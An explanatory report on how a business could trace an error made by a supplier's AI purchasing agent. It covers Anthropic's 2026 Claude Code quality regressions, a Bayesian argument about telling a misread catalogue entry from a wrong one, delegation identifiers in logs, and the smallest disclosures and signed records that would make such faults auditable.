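These methods don't transfer easily to X's agent. The manufacturer probably can't set the temperature, see the probabilities or ask for a single token, and each call may start a long and expensive search. If X names its model, the manufacturer can monitor that model's public API instead, but it would miss changes to X's instructions, tools and catalogue. Even if the manufacturer detects a change, it can't tell from the probabilities or the border inputs whether the cause is a new model or new hardware.

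### A vendor's fault that outsiders could not explain

Vendors themselves can take weeks to find such faults. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse. Chauvin and colleagues note that the bugs went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

A case from spring 2026 shows more clearly what an outsider could and couldn't have worked out. Users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes:

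| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | March 4 to April 7 | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| An instruction to write shorter answers | April 16 to April 20 | Coding quality fell |

With the second change, Anthropic meant to delete a session's old reasoning once, after an hour without activity, to make the session cheaper to resume. A bug caused the software to delete it again on every later turn, so the agent kept working without a record of why it had chosen its earlier steps.

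A careful user could have discovered part of this from outside by comparing sessions that had been idle for over an hour with sessions that had not. But a weaker model could have caused the same forgetfulness, and the user could not see which reasoning the software had deleted. Even with the code and logs, Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Its tests did not reproduce the problem at first, partly because two unrelated changes hid it from staff.

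The fault in the short-answer instruction was too small for most customers to measure. Anthropic found it by removing lines from the agent's instructions one at a time and running a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. If that meant a fall from 80% to 77% of tasks solved, a customer would need to run about 2,900 tasks before the change and 2,900 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

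Anthropic says these changes did not affect its API, so a customer who monitored the model through the API with either of Chauvin and colleagues' methods would have had no warning of them.

Anthropic says users made it possible to find the problems by sending feedback or posting specific, reproducible examples. But those users depended on the company to act. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's slow response to complaints was testing developers' loyalty. Anthropic replied that it had documented the causes in full.

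### Two faults with the same output

More calls would not have helped the users if two possible causes predicted the same answers. In the purchasing case, for example, suppose the investigator has traced the error to X's hop and has two explanations left. X's language model may have misread a correct catalogue entry, or X's catalogue tool may have returned a wrong entry that the model copied.

Bayes' rule gives the effect of the evidence:

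odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. If a misreading and a wrong entry would each produce PS-4417 in 30% of runs, the ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.3 = 1, so seeing PS-4417 leaves the odds unchanged. If the runs are independent, the odds are still unchanged after 100 calls, however many of the answers are wrong, because each call multiplies them by 1. The manufacturer can use those calls to estimate the error rate precisely, but not to determine which explanation is correct.

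The argument applies only when the explanations predict the same frequencies. If a wrong entry produced PS-4417 every time and a misreading only 30% of the time, ten wrong answers in a row would favour the wrong entry by about 170,000 to 1 (1 ÷ 0.3¹⁰). A single right answer would rule out the wrong entry, unless somebody had corrected the catalogue in the meantime. But a model can misread the same entry every time, and a search tool can return the wrong entry only occasionally, so an investigator who doesn't know how X's agent works can usually find a version of either explanation that fits the answers.

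The manufacturer might be able to tell them apart by asking X's agent to copy out the whole catalogue entry, since a model that misreads a number when summarising may still copy it correctly. But the same model would produce the copy, and it could repeat its mistake or invent an entry to match its earlier answer.

The catalogue tool's reply, saved by ordinary program code before the model reads it, would show whether the model made the error. If the reply contains PS-4471, the model misread it. If it contains PS-4417, the error came from the tool or the catalogue. Even if the log were wrong 1% of the time under either explanation, it would give a likelihood ratio of 99 and raise a 50% probability to 99% for the explanation it supports. The investigator would then need the catalogue's entry for that day to tell a faulty search tool from a faulty catalogue.

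Chen and colleagues argue that records of outputs alone have limited practical value for repairing a system. But the manufacturer doesn't have to repair X's agent. Once it knows the error arose in X's hop, it can ask for a refund, add a checker or change vendors. The cause matters if the replacement vendor uses the same catalogue, because the manufacturer could then receive the same wrong seal again.

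### Identical logs, different delegations

Even a complete log of calls may not show which job each call belonged to. Sharma and Shah want to close this gap with delegation identifiers. They rely on a result from Mishra and Sharad (2026), *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*. A delegation here is the authority a user gives an agent to carry out a job, and it may cover many separate actions.

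Mishra and Sharad prove that if a log doesn't record delegations, different assignments of the same actions to delegations can produce exactly the same log. The proof assigns the actions in any such log to two delegations in two different ways. The log stays the same because nothing in it depends on the assignment, so nobody can recover the true assignment from it.

In one of their examples, an agent reads a document, searches a Slack channel, reads a second document, posts a draft summary to the channel and writes a report. Each action has its own trace. Grouping the actions by time gives one job, by application two, and by trace five, and the log is consistent with all three.

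Another example, with six actions, is meant to show that grouping by trace and grouping by application can differ, but as printed the two groupings are the same. Every action in the first trace uses Google Drive, and no action in the second does. The proof doesn't depend on this example.

The result is close to a truism, since people can't in general recover information that nobody recorded. It doesn't show how often the ambiguity occurs, but Mishra and Sharad's simulations give some idea of when it might. In two of the three simulated workflows, the actions under a typical delegation were scattered over 35 and 55 unconnected pieces of the trace record. In the third, they were all in one piece.

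The manufacturer would have this problem if two employees ordered seals at the same time. X's log might show four catalogue searches for the manufacturer's account without showing which one led to PS-4417. Two of the searches might be retries.

Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools that attaches a delegation identifier to each call as it happens. It also links each delegation to its parent, as AOS does. If a call arrives without an identifier, the gateway marks it as unassigned, so nobody mistakes a missing record for an action outside any delegation. The gateway can't record actions that bypass it. It wouldn't show whether X's model misread the catalogue, because it doesn't examine the content of the calls.

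*Auditable Agents* proposes measuring such gaps by the share of actions for which an investigator can recover the full chain of responsibility. The manufacturer currently cannot recover that chain for any action inside X's agent.

### The smallest useful disclosures

X could restore much of what the manufacturer lacks without revealing its full instructions or its model's reasoning:

| What the manufacturer lacks | Smallest disclosure | Main costs to X |
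|---|---|---|
| The path inside X's hop | The name, start and end of each step, including calls to other companies | Separating customers' records; revealing its suppliers and methods |
| The job each action belonged to | A delegation identifier attached to each call | Running a gateway; getting its own suppliers to pass the identifier on |
| Evidence to separate a misreading from a wrong entry | The catalogue tool's reply | Storage; perhaps permission from the catalogue's owner |
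| Assurance that two runs are comparable | A version number that changes with the model, instructions, tools or catalogue | Tracking every change; revealing how often it makes them |
| A test of the suspected cause | A rerun from a saved state, carried out by X | Keeping old states and models; staff time |

The version number is probably the easiest to provide. X's agent card already has one, but X decides when to change it and may not know when its model supplier has changed something. X calls the model directly, so it is better placed than the manufacturer to run the border-input test, if the model accepts a low temperature.

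The list of steps would take little storage. At Dapper's average of 426 bytes per span, a run of 20 steps needs about 8.5 kilobytes, and 300 runs a day for 30 days need about 77 megabytes. X would sometimes have to keep the records at least that long, because a wrong part may sit in a storeroom for weeks before anybody tries to fit it. The content of the catalogue replies would take more space and raise more confidentiality questions. X could keep the replies on its own machines and release a single one when a customer disputes an answer.

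The manufacturer would still have to trust what X discloses. Reid and colleagues recommend that each company cryptographically sign its records. A signature commits X to one version of events, so X can't quietly replace the record once a dispute begins, but it doesn't prove that a recorded action happened.

Stronger proof of which model produced an answer is possible. Chauvin and colleagues' paper on log probabilities describes zkLLM, which proves this mathematically, but each proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is too slow for a busy service. Another method, TOPLOC, takes less computation but, like zkLLM, needs the provider's cooperation. Neither would show that the catalogue was right, so for the wrong seal, a signed copy of one catalogue reply would be more useful than proof of which model processed it.
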